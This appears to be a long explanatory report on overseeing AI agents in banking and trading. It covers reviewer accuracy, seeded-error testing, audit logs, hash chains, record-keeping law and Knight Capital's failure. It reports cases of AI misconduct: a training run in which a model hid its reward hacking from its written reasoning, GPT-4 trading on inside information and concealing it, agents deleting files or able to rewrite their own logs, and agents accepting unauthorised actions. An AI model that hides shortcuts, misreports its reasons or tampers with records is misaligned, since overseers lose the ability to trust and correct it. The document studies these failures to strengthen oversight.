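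In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action let through 96 of 238 overreaching actions (40%). Another group first wrote standing rules that could allow a type of action, forbid it or require the agent to ask. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved most of what the agent asked for, so they let through about 20 percentage points more of the overreaching actions than the first group.

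A bank could object that its reviewers know their work better than volunteers do. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) recruited 36 people who could program in Python and had them oversee a coding agent. In some tasks, the researchers planted a defect in the agent's code that the automatic checks did not reveal. They had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

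Participants found and fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. In 65 tasks they made at least one check beyond the compulsory one, so few of the failures came from doing nothing. But in 23 of those tasks the extra checks were generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In five others, participants produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it. They spent 10.8 minutes on average when they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes when they didn't.

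In 34 of the 43 failures, participants rated their confidence at four or five out of five. A bank therefore can't rely on asking reviewers whether they are catching mistakes, or on checking that they opened the file and clicked through it.

### Ben Green's argument against relying on human oversight

Ben Green, who studies technology and public policy at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Drawing on earlier evidence of this kind, he argued that people cannot reliably do what those policies ask of them. Requiring a person to oversee a faulty algorithm therefore leaves the fault in place. It also makes the algorithm easier to adopt, because officials can present the person as a safeguard and blame that person when something goes wrong.

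One of Green's own experiments supports the first step. According to *Man and machine*, Green and Chen found in 2019 that people given an algorithm's recommendations made better predictions than people without them, but significantly worse predictions than the algorithm.

By this argument, a bank might hesitate to launch a dispute agent that gets 10% of claims wrong, but launch it once someone proposes that staff check the results. If staff catch half of the errors, the bank has approved a 5% error rate that it would never have accepted openly. That rate also excludes the cases where staff needlessly override the agent.

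*Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants overseeing a system made better and faster decisions when they had only one action to select, but felt less responsible than participants who could choose between several. A screen with a single "approve" button might therefore improve decisions while weakening the sense of responsibility that oversight policies depend on. The Parliament Magazine gives an extreme case of responsibility without control. In 2018, a self-driving car gave its safety driver 0.2 seconds' warning to take over before it killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg.

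Before a public agency adopted an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would be able to review the justification and evidence. In a policy brief on the draft AI Act, Walter (2023) similarly recommended human overseers only where there is proof that they prevent harm in the specific case.

### When review has improved decisions

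Green's critics can point to a field experiment on loan applications in *The Power of Disagreement*, in which Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025) found that evaluators working with an algorithm made better decisions than evaluators or the algorithm alone. Lu told ASU News (*Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, 2026) that the gains came from a fairly small set of cases in which evaluators corrected a specific mistake. Evaluators did best when they overrode the algorithm because its stated reasons contradicted each other, but those who disagreed too often made decisions worse.

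Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. Its AI examines more than 20,000 variables and recommends whether to lend, how much and at what rate. A loan officer then meets the applicant online for about half an hour and makes the final decision. On average, the officers' terms earned more than the AI's terms would have. Officers added more value when they had gathered information that the AI lacked, such as whether an applicant's family would help or why a lawsuit had arisen. They added less at peak hours, around national holidays, when they shared a home town with the borrower and when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues.

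Chen and colleagues measured profits only on loans that the officers approved, so their results leave out any profit lost when an officer refused a good borrower whom the AI would have accepted.

People judge less well without new information. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025), a randomised experiment on car loans, found that an algorithm's loans earned 10.2% more profit than loans that people had underwritten. People did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but worse on complex ones. A reviewer who rereads the dispute agent's file is in a similar position, with the same facts as the agent and less capacity to process them. A reviewer who rang the customer with the blocked card might have learned that her son had bought a game.

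In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, so having a reviewer is not enough. They say overseers must be able to get the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. Overseers also need the authority, skill and willingness to intervene, and a feasible way to do so in the circumstances.

To stop a wrong refund in a card dispute, a reviewer needs the shop's reply on her screen, time to read it, knowledge of what a forged receipt looks like, and the authority to stop the refund without her manager's permission. She must also be willing to stop it. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI output quickly, and a reviewer with a target of 160 cases a day falls behind when she takes time to investigate one.

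Reviewers also need feedback, because they can't tell good overrides from bad ones if they never learn how a case ended. Professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study complained that they didn't get this information. In the coding experiment, participants saw their results after three tasks, and their success with hidden defects then rose from 28% to 51%. Some of that gain may have come from practice, and their confidence did not become more accurate.

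Gaube and colleagues tried out their framework on four examples, including hiring and air traffic control. In the hiring example, they found a risk that two overseers would each leave a problem to the other. But the exercises only described oversight, so they can't show that an organisation that meets the conditions suffers less harm.

The lending studies are strong evidence that people can sometimes oversee an algorithm usefully. They do not justify a policy that only requires a person to be present, because the same officers added less value when they were tired or chasing a target. Green's demand for evidence in advance therefore seems right. A bank can meet it more easily than a court can, because it handles thousands of similar cases a day and learns the outcomes of many of them within weeks.

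### What helps reviewers find mistakes

Showing reviewers the evidence has the best support among the common remedies. The results of Hossain and colleagues support it, and Lu reported that loan evaluators who could see the algorithm's reasons disagreed with it about as often as before but were better at choosing when to disagree. For a disputed payment, the useful evidence might be the shop's reply, the delivery address and a list of the payments the agent has already requested. A message that the agent is 93% confident gives the reviewer nothing to check. However, Hossain and colleagues did not test a confidence score against evidence, so the case for preferring evidence rests partly on reasoning.

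Evidence can also mislead reviewers. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, a 2026 Microsoft Research paper by Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, introduces a display that sets out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The 12 people who tested it found errors faster, but their overall accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process.

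Whether an explanation helps people catch an error also depends on the type of error. The FCA's *Credit where credit is due* tested how well consumers could judge explanations of credit decisions. Listing the data behind a decision made it harder for them to spot wrong data but easier to challenge faulty logic, according to AFIA's *FCA releases Research Note on the role of AI in credit decisions*, a summary by a finance industry body. Bank staff might react differently from consumers, so a bank should test a new display on its own reviewers, using cases where it already knows the right answer.

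The bank can measure how often reviewers catch the system's mistakes by seeding, which means slipping known errors into their ordinary work. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into X-ray pictures of luggage. The bank would take old or invented claims, attach a wrong decision to each and have the payment system ignore them. If its 14 reviewers handle 2,200 cases a day and 1% are seeded, the bank gets 22 test results a day. Within a week it would know the team's detection rate to within about ten percentage points. Measuring one reviewer's rate as precisely would take about three months. The bank should also seed some correct decisions that look suspicious, to measure how often reviewers override the system needlessly.

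Seeding known errors has a sound basis as a way to measure detection, because the defects that Dissanayake and colleagues planted exposed failures that participants' confidence had hidden. It is less certain whether seeding keeps people alert. Participants fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a task with an obvious failure, but in 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second situation, but if the pattern holds, an annual training day with known errors would do little for the rest of the year, and reviewers would need seeded cases most days.

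Another remedy is to have reviewers decide before they see the agent's proposal, so that they don't anchor on it. In an experiment from *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), an AI system passed the questions it was least sure about to people and showed them its suggestions. They adopted the suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. Yet on the questions the AI got wrong, they were no less accurate than people who worked without suggestions. They may have made the AI's mistakes in place of their own, in which case hiding the suggestion would not have helped much. The experiment did not test people who answered first and saw the suggestion afterwards.

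Having reviewers decide before they see the agent's answer also removes most of the time saved by using an agent, so a bank could do this only for some claims. The 200 claims it randomly selects for review each day are a good choice. At five minutes each, they would take about 17 hours of reviewers' time, and the reviewers' answers would be independent of the agent's.

Rotating staff between reviewing and other work has the weakest support. The Chinese lender's results suggest that tired officers add less value, and Gaube and colleagues note that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring. Both are reasons to expect rotation to help, but neither source tested it. Since rotation costs little, a bank might reasonably try it anyway.

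### Why an override rate alone proves nothing

Banks can easily count how often reviewers overrule a system, and a manager might take a rate that looks reasonable as proof that review works. Suppose three teams each review the dispute agent's 20,000 cases and overturn 400 decisions, a rate of 2%.

| How the team chooses what to overturn | Mistakes corrected | New errors created | Wrong decisions left |
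|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect judgement | 400 | 0 | 0 |
| Right half the time | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| At random | 8 | 392 | 784 |

Reviewers with the same override rate could have removed every error, left the number of errors unchanged or nearly doubled it. A change in the rate is just as ambiguous, since a fall from 2% to 1% may mean that the agent has improved or that the reviewers have stopped reading. Setting a target for overrides would make matters worse, because reviewers who were short at the end of the month could override sound decisions to meet it.

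A very low overturn rate limits how many mistakes the reviewers can have corrected. If the agent makes 400 mistakes a day and reviewers overturn ten decisions, they have corrected at most ten mistakes. To learn more, the bank has to sample both the overturned and the approved decisions, have someone else decide those claims afresh, and compare the answers. Together with the seeded cases, this gives the share of wrong decisions that reviewers correct and the share of right decisions that they change to wrong ones, which are the two figures needed for the calculation.

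### What happens to skill when staff only approve

Even a team that does well on these measures may get worse with time. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get for the moments when it fails. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply this to AI agents, arguing that overseeing them wears down the abilities that oversight requires. They cite research from several fields in which people who relied on automated systems lost skill, vigilance or the ability to recognise abnormal cases. Theirs is a position paper that draws on other people's studies and adds no new measurements.

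The experiments on reviewers support part of that case. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants who rated themselves advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects, compared with 39% for intermediate programmers and 17% for beginners. Experience of using AI agents made no detectable difference. Very experienced radiologists also resisted wrong suggestions better than beginners. If knowing the work helps people catch mistakes, and approving proposals doesn't maintain that knowledge, reviewers will catch fewer mistakes each year. These experiments were too short to show whether this happens.

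New staff may be worse at catching mistakes than experienced staff. A clerk who settled disputes by hand for ten years knows how shops behave when they are in the wrong. Someone who joins after the agent is introduced may never learn this and may rely on shortcuts instead. Dhanorkar (2026) interviewed 17 software developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that some treated passed tests as a guarantee that an agent's code was correct. A new disputes reviewer might trust a tidy summary in the same way.

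The Chinese lender shows how a whole organisation can lose a skill. It relied on loan officers until 2020, let its AI decide alone from 2021, and brought human judgement back in 2023. It used different officers from those it had employed before, and had to hire experienced people from other lenders. It could do this because other lenders still employed such people. If most of them had automated at the same time, the company would have found few people to hire.

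Poor review can also make the agent worse. If the bank trains the next version on its reviewers' decisions, every mistake they approve becomes an example of a correct answer. Mitchell and colleagues warn of this kind of feedback loop.

They propose that organisations rotate staff, train them to recognise fatigue and preserve their knowledge of the underlying work. The disputes team could also use the 200 random claims to preserve that knowledge. Each of the 14 reviewers would settle about 14 claims a day from scratch, including the phone calls. Nobody knows whether 14 is enough to maintain the skill, but the bank could find out by comparing the seeded-error results of reviewers who do this work with those of reviewers who only approve.

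## What records let an action be reconstructed?

When reviewers miss a wrong refund, the bank can work out what happened only from records it made at the time. Some of these records are standing documentation, which describes what the dispute agent is for, how the bank tested it, and who approved it. Investigators can use this to judge whether the bank had good reason to let the agent pay refunds at all. The audit trail is a time-ordered record from which they can reconstruct a single action, its inputs and its approvals, such as why one customer received £60 on a particular morning.

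Test reports can show that the agent is usually right, but a bank also needs an audit trail to explain the refund. The audit trail lists every step the agent took, and the bank needs documentation to know whether the agent was supposed to take each one.

Standing documentation changes only when the bank changes something, but the dispute agent adds to its audit trail with every step it takes. If each of its 20,000 daily cases took five steps, it would add about 100,000 entries a day. The bank also has to keep old versions of the documentation, because someone investigating a December refund in March needs the agent's instructions as they stood in December.

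Comparing the bank's documents with the audit trail can reveal a problem before any customer complains. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on trading agents built on language models, notes that the documented use of an agent can become out of date, because a new prompt or model may lead the agent to call new tools or trade more often. If the documents describe an agent that only settles disputes, but the audit trail shows it changing 30 customers' addresses a day, either the documents or the permissions are wrong.

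### What one entry contains

Ren and colleagues propose testing whether a reviewer can reconstruct a single decision from the records alone, including its inputs, what the agent looked up, its tool calls, its output and any human intervention.

To pass that test, the bank needs an entry for every step. For the customer whose son had bought a game, the wrong refund might be the fourth step of five. Before it, the agent read her claim, looked up the order at the shop and labelled the claim "probable fraud". Afterwards it blocked her card. A full entry for the refund could look like this:

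| Field | Entry | Why an investigator needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Case and step | Case 48213, step 4 of 5 | To find the steps before and after |
| Time | 3 December 2026; request at 09:14:06, reply at 09:14:07 | To put events from different systems in order |
| Agent identity | Dispute agent, using its own account; started by the customer's online claim | To rule out an employee or another program |
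| Model and prompt version | Provider's model, version 7.2; bank's instructions, version 31, in use since 2 December | To compare decisions before and after a change |
| Data retrieved | Stored copies of the claim and card payment (step 1), the shop's order (step 2) and the fraud label (step 3) | To see which facts the agent was working from |
| Tool call | "Issue refund", £60.00, to the card that made the payment | To see what the agent requested, whatever its letter to the customer said |
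| Result | Accepted; £60.00 credited once, payment reference 90577 | To confirm that the money moved |
| Permission relied on | Refunds on personal cards, granted by the head of card disputes on 1 October | To establish whether the agent was allowed to do this |
| Limits checked | £100 per claim: passed. Earlier refund of this payment: none. Hourly and daily totals: passed | To tell a limit that failed from one that never existed |
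| Human approval | Not required up to £100 | To identify who agreed, and what they saw |
| Stated reason for approval | None | To judge whether the reviewer really decided |

The last two fields matter more for larger claims. If a reviewer approved a £3,000 claim eight seconds after opening it, the recorded reason "evidence checked" is not very credible. The entry should include the reason, the times the claim was opened and approved, and a copy of what was on the reviewer's screen.

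Records can easily fail to show which of several permissions covered an action, so an investigator may have to work it out later. Ren and colleagues describe a research design by Gong, Samawi and Medda that avoids this problem. The agent can only propose a transaction. Ordinary code then checks the agent's identity and mandate, the policy version and any approvals. If they pass, it issues a one-time token for that exact transaction, which links the action to the authority behind it. In tests, the design refused all 36 unauthorised actions and passed all eight valid ones, while an agent with the rules in its prompt accepted 20 of the 36 unauthorised actions. The tests show that the mechanism works, but the cases were too few to show much about how it would perform in a busy bank.

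### Tracing the refund to its cause

The customer complains that evening, after the ticket machine has declined her card. The bank's investigators start with the entry for the refund and find nothing wrong with it. The payment system received a permitted request, within every limit, and paid it once, so the mistake must have come earlier.

The order number in the payment record from step 1 is 0073915, but at step 2 the agent asked the shop for order 73915. The shop's system returned somebody else's order, for a £45 lamp sent to an address in Leeds. The customer lives in Bristol, so at step 3 the agent labelled the claim "probable fraud", which was reasonable given the order it had received. The right order had gone to the customer's own address, and the label, the refund and the card block all resulted from the two missing zeros.

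A few lines of code could also have stopped the case at step 2 by comparing the £45 order for the lamp with the £60 payment.

The investigators still need to know why the agent dropped the zeros. They search for other disputes with the same shop and find that the agent kept the zeros under version 30 of its instructions and dropped them under version 31. The standing documentation shows that version 31 added a line about removing unnecessary characters from reference numbers, and names the people who wrote and approved it. The timing could be a coincidence, so the investigators can run the stored case 50 times with each version. If the agent drops the zeros in most runs with version 31 and in none with version 30, the change to version 31 is the cause.

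They can then work forwards. The shop accounts for 100 disputes a day and the new instructions have been in use for two days, so about 200 customers may have been affected. Some of their refunds will be right anyway, because some of the customers really were defrauded. The label may also have lowered some customers' credit limits. Correcting the refunds won't restore those limits, and the bank will find the connection only if it recorded which programs read the label.

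Ren and colleagues found no agent design that records which later decisions relied on which stored belief. This gap matters because errors in stored beliefs can last. In one experiment they describe, researchers tampered with a trading agent's stored state, and the agent lost 61% of its money while the risk controls failed to stop the loss. Corrupted memory in the same study persisted from one session to the next.

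Tracing is even harder when several agents share the work. The best automated method tested on Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of failed runs by teams of agents, identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases but the decisive step in only 14.2%. Newer models may well do better. A bank that keeps typed links between entries, such as "this label came from that order", reduces the guesswork.

### Why running the agent again gives a different answer

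If a customer complains and the organisation has stored only the claim, giving it to the agent again usually won't reproduce the decision. A language model chooses each word partly at random from the likely candidates, and one different word early on can lead to a different tool call. Setting the randomness to zero helps, but small rounding differences in the provider's computers can still change the result when two words are almost equally likely. The provider may also have updated the model since. The agent would also be working from different facts, because the customer's account now contains a refund and the shop may have corrected its records.

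Ren and colleagues report a test by Khatchadourian, who ran tool-using agents more than 4,700 times on identical inputs across three financial tasks. The most capable models gave repeatable results between 50% and 96% of the time. Much smaller models were almost perfectly repeatable but only 20% to 42% accurate, so repeatable answers aren't necessarily correct. Even at 96%, replaying a day's 20,000 disputes would produce a different answer in about 800 of them. If the replay of a disputed case gives a different answer, an investigator can't tell whether chance, a new model version or a changed input caused the difference.

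The bank therefore has to save, at the time, the exact text the model received, the text it produced and every reply from a tool. It needs copies rather than links, because a link to the customer's file would show her March address, and the investigators need the address the agent saw in December.

With those copies, the bank can rerun the agent to estimate how often it makes a mistake on given inputs, as in the case of the missing zeros. A rerun can't establish what happened on a particular morning, though, and the bank can't do one at all once the provider retires the model.

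### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

An agent that can edit its own log can destroy the evidence of its mistakes, even without intending to deceive. The life insurer's agent that tried to delete data files could just as easily have tried to delete logs, and a fraudster who misleads an agent into paying a refund could also mislead it into altering the log entry. Ren and colleagues classify any record that an agent can rewrite, however detailed, as self-report.

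The bank can instead put a separate program, often called a gateway, between the agent and its tools. The gateway records each request, passes it on and records the reply. The agent has no permission to change this log. The payment system also keeps its own entry for the same refund. The engineers who write the agent's instructions shouldn't be able to edit the log either, since the author of version 31 has a reason to want it changed.

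The bank also has to decide what the gateway does when it can't write to the log. If the gateway refuses the request, no refund goes out without an entry, but a full disk would stop every refund. A bank might reasonably let a card block through and accept a gap in the record, because a thief may be spending the customer's money.

### What a hash chain proves

Somebody at the bank has to administer the log, and that person could alter it. A hash chain makes such changes detectable. It relies on a hash function, which turns a record of any length into a short string of fixed length. Changing a single character of the record produces a very different string, and with a good hash function nobody can feasibly construct a second record that produces the same string.

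In a chain, the bank computes the hash of each record together with the hash before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1) ‖ record i)

The symbol ‖ means that the two are joined end to end, and the chain starts from a fixed value, h(0). If someone changes the refund in record 4 from £60 to £600, a checker who recomputes h(4) gets a different value from the one in the log. Each later hash depends on the one before it, so none of those match either.

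An insider who controls the whole log could recompute every hash from h(4) onwards and leave a chain that looks valid. The bank can prevent this by regularly sending the latest hash to someone the insider can't influence, such as an outside auditor. If the bank sends one every hour, the insider can rewrite at most an hour of entries, or about 4,200 at the dispute agent's usual rate, because older entries must match a hash already sent.

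The chain then proves that nobody has changed, removed or reordered the earlier entries since the bank sent that hash. It doesn't prove that the log is complete or that its entries are true. If a refund bypassed the gateway through an old connection, it was never logged, and the chain is still intact. If the gateway's clock was an hour slow, or the shop returned the wrong order, the chain preserves the error.

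To check that the log is complete, the bank has to compare it with a record from elsewhere. If the payment system paid 12,000 refunds in a day and the log contains 11,997, three are missing. Ren and colleagues recommend the same check for trading agents, and give an invented example in which the agent's figure for its holding is 3,000 shares but the broker's statement shows 2,800. An outside record also helps the bank check whether the log's entries are correct, because the broker is unlikely to have made the same mistake as the agent.

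### Why the agent's own explanation is weak evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this is often the most readable part of the record. FINOS, an open-source finance body, has written a control for financial firms, *Agent Decision Audit and Explainability*, which calls for them to record an agent's reasoning along with its actions. The reasoning is worth storing, but investigators should test whether it is accurate.

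Google measured how unreliable a model's written reasoning can become. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for "reward hacking" (earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the task instead of doing it properly) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The detailed figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

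During the run, words connected with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning. Features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common, so the model hadn't stopped taking shortcuts. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

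This was a small run, and Google did not use it in any released model, so the percentages may not apply to a commercial agent. But a bank that buys a model may not know whether similar pressure affected its training. Even at the end of the run, the model's written reasoning included admissions of nearly two thirds of its shortcuts. This suggests that an investigator should take an admission seriously but conclude very little from the absence of one.

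Agents have also misled people about their reasons. In an experiment that Ren and colleagues describe, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn had GPT-4, an older model, manage investments under pressure and gave it inside information about a company. In most runs it traded on the information, and it rarely admitted this when reporting to its manager. Ren and colleagues also cite work on financial classification in which the inputs that models said mattered did not match the inputs that drove their answers. In one test on prediction markets, every model's stated confidence was too high.

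An explanation can also be accurate and still miss the cause. In the refund case, the agent might write that the delivery address differed from the customer's, which was true of the order it had retrieved. It couldn't mention the missing zeros because it had not noticed them, and only the tool call showed that they were missing.

### Which records trading agents keep

Researchers who build and test trading agents mostly keep the weakest kind of evidence. Ren and colleagues checked published studies for ten types of record. The most common were reasoning text and time-stamped inputs, which are easy to capture. Four other types each appeared in only a handful of studies: links between an order and its purpose, records of human intervention, confirmation from a broker or exchange, and replays on identical inputs. Many studies had none of the ten.

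They also checked for five elements that a reviewer would need to reconstruct a trade: time-stamped inputs, reasoning, a link from the order to its purpose, the model's version and configuration, and any human intervention. The most any study recorded was three, and the missing elements varied between studies.

| Study | Recorded | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena and NextFund | Inputs, reasoning, link from order to purpose | Model version, human intervention |
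| FinAbstain | Inputs, reasoning, referral to a person | Link from order to purpose, model version |
| Gong, Samawi and Medda's design | Link from order to purpose, approvals, version of the policy | Inputs, reasoning |

A system with only the first row's records would have stored the order for the lamp and the agent's remark about the address, but not the change from version 30 to version 31. The bank could then have corrected the one wrong refund without finding the cause of about 200 doubtful cases.

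The survey covers published research, and a bank's live system may keep far better records than an academic prototype because the law requires some of them. Still, research prototypes tend to become the basis of commercial products. Ren and colleagues call their results provisional because one person did the coding, often from summaries of the studies. Only two of the studies addressed audit, incident review or examination by a financial supervisor, which suggests that few researchers have designed agents with an investigator in mind.

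### What the law requires firms to keep

The EU's AI Act makes the same distinction between documentation and audit trail. Under Article 11, the provider of a high-risk system must draw up technical documentation before the system goes on the market and keep it up to date. This documentation covers the system's purpose, design, tests and arrangements for human oversight. Article 12 requires the system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. These records must help to identify risks and substantial changes, and to monitor how the system works in use.

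Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers. Other laws, in particular data-protection law, can change that period. Financial firms keep the logs with the documentation that financial-services law already requires. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the duties have been postponed and will apply to credit and insurance systems from 2 December 2027. Grepture, a software vendor with an interest in the matter, points out that firms can easily switch on six months of storage in 2027 but cannot recover records they never made.

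The Act is vague about what a log entry must contain. It lists minimum fields, such as the times of each use and the people who verified a match, only for remote biometric identification. A lender could log the time and result of every credit decision, omit which version of the instructions the system used, and still reasonably argue that it had complied.

Trading rules are older and more exact about orders. In the United States, Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires brokers to keep records of customers' orders, among others, for at least three years, and some other records for at least six. Since January 2023, brokers that keep these records electronically have been able to use either storage that nobody can overwrite or erase, or a time-stamped audit trail from which they can recreate any record that someone has altered or deleted. A hash chain alone would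 not satisfy the second option, because it shows that a record has changed but cannot restore the original.

In the EU, a technical standard called RTS 6 requires high-frequency trading firms to record the details of every order immediately after sending it and to keep those records for five years. It also requires firms that trade by algorithm to record each material change to their software, including what changed, when, who made the change and who approved it. If a similar rule had applied to the dispute agent, the change records would have led investigators directly to version 31.

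| Rule | Who keeps the record | What they keep | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 11 | Provider of a high-risk system | Technical documentation | Ten years after the system goes on the market (under Article 18) |
| AI Act, Articles 12 and 19 | Provider | Automatic logs under its control | Six months |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployer | Automatic logs under its control | Six months |
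| SEC Rule 17a-4 | US broker | Order records and other business records | Three or six years, depending on the record |
| RTS 6 | EU high-frequency trading firm | Details of every order | Five years |

None of these rules clearly covers all the records an agent produces. Algorithmic trading is not on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, and the broker rules concern the firm's books. Ren and colleagues point out that neither settles whether a firm must keep an agent's prompts, the data it retrieved, changes to its memory or its reasoning. A broker could therefore have a complete record of an agent's purchases without any record of why it made them.

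The dispute agent is probably outside all of these rules, so its bank has to decide how long to keep the agent's records. Six months would be too short, because British customers can usually take a complaint to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between consumers and financial firms, up to six years after the event.

### Privacy and the cost of storage

Keeping everything for six years would conflict with data protection law. European and British law require a firm to hold only the personal data it needs for its purpose (data minimisation) and to hold it no longer than necessary. To settle one £60 claim, the dispute agent might read three months of card payments, including one to a clinic. A complete audit trail stores a second copy of the clinic payment somewhere the customer doesn't know about. Morrison Foerster report that, under the OCC's framework, a bank may consider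 the data it creates through prompts, outputs and logs as well as the data it feeds into the system.

The best remedy is to have the agent retrieve less data. If it needs only payments to the disputed shop, limiting its permission to those payments keeps the customer's other data out of both the agent's reach and the log. The bank can also limit who may read the log and record each time someone reads it.

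After that, the bank has to choose what to delete and when. It might keep full entries for 13 months, then delete the letters and retrieved data but keep the times, amounts, versions, permissions and approvals for six years. In the fifth year, an investigator could still establish that the agent paid £60 within its limits under version 31, but could no longer find the missing zeros. The bank would hold less data about its customers but be less able to explain old decisions. Keeping full entries for longer is easier to justify for a refused mortgage than for a £60 refund.

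Deletion also conflicts with a hash chain, because removing a letter from an entry would break every later link. The usual solution is to store the letter separately and put only its hash in the chain, so that the bank can delete the letter without breaking the chain. The bank should add a long random value to the letter before hashing it, and delete that value along with the letter. Otherwise, someone could recover short or predictable data, such as a date of birth, by hashing every possibility until one matched.

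Storage itself is cheap for a simple agent. Suppose each step adds four kilobytes of text, about 700 words, and the model receives all the text so far at each step. Saving the full input every time takes 60 kilobytes for a five-step case, or 1.2 gigabytes a day for 20,000 cases. At an assumed 2p per gigabyte per month, storing a year's records would cost about £9 a month.

Long chains of steps need more storage, because the log saves the early text again at every step. With 200 steps a case, the same method would take about 80 megabytes per case and 1.6 terabytes a day, and storing a year's records would cost nearly £12,000 a month. If the bank instead saves each piece of text once and refers to it afterwards by its hash, the cost falls to about £120 a month and the records still contain everything an investigator needs.

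## How are harmful actions detected, stopped and reversed?

An audit trail lets investigators explain a wrong refund weeks later, but by then the same fault may have produced thousands more. A firm also has to notice harmful actions as they happen, stop them and repair the damage. The American broker Knight Capital failed to do this on 1 August 2012, when its automated system made unwanted trades for about 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million.

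### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

The SEC's 2013 settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, traces the loss to Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg was part of a router that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. A counter stopped Power Peg once it had traded enough shares to fill a customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

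In late July 2012 Knight installed new code on the router. The code reused the flag that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician did not copy it to one of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept trading because its counter no longer worked. It turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades.

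Knight had received warnings. From 8:01 that morning, an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that contained the words "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

After the market opened, senior employees at Knight saw large positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Their monitoring screen did not display the limit and fell behind when trading was heavy. It also had no connection to the router, so exceeding the limit did not stop any orders. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion. If the positions built up evenly, they passed the $2 million limit in less than a second.

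Staff then tried to repair the router while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, so the flag switched on Power Peg there too. The SEC found that Knight's engineers had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

Knight had also missed an earlier chance to fix its controls. In October 2011 one of its trading desks used leftover test data to quote prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm changed that system but did not consider whether other systems could send mistaken orders. Knight paid $12 million to settle the 2012 case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

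### What trading rules require

The market access rule, Rule 15c3-5 (*17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, Code of Federal Regulations, 2011), requires a broker's controls to reject any order that would take the firm or a customer over a preset credit or capital limit. The controls must also reject orders that exceed sensible limits on price or size, or that look like duplicates. A check on total positions would have stopped Knight's router almost at once.

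With narrow exceptions, the broker must keep these controls under its "direct and exclusive control". But FINRA's *Market Access Rule* lists examination findings of brokers relying on vendors' controls they did not understand, and letting a trading venue set their financial limits. It also warns about temporary increases in limits that are never reversed.

The EU's equivalent is RTS 6 (*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589*, 2017). It requires limits on price, value, volume and the number of messages a firm sends to an exchange. It also requires a throttle that disables a trading system after a set number of repeated executions until a designated employee switches it back on.

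RTS 6 requires a firm to have two safeguards against problems that get past those limits. First, the trader in charge and an independent risk function must both monitor algorithmic trading in real time, with alerts that reach them within five seconds of an event. Second, the firm must have a "kill functionality" to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately. In its guidance *Kill functionality* (2017), the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's market regulators, treats this as an emergency measure that must work across every trading venue the firm uses. It cannot undo completed trades, so at Knight it could have stopped further trading but not reversed the trades already made.

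ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (February 2026) explains how strict these limits should be. A hard block is a limit that traders cannot override themselves or avoid by splitting a large order into smaller ones. A soft block warns traders as they approach a limit, and they may override it. The briefing follows a review that ESMA began after a 2022 flash crash in the Nordic markets. Most firms in the review had controls on orders, but these varied and were not always robust.

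The briefing also covers trading systems that use AI. Firms should be able to explain how AI affects an algorithm's decisions, and should guard against small recalibrations that add up to a material change nobody has tested. If a vendor supplies the algorithm, the firm must be able to suspend it without the vendor's consent. ESMA also considers a system subject to the rules even if a trader approves its orders, because the computer has still chosen the price, timing or quantity. The briefing interprets binding rules but is not itself binding.

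### Which trading controls suit other agents

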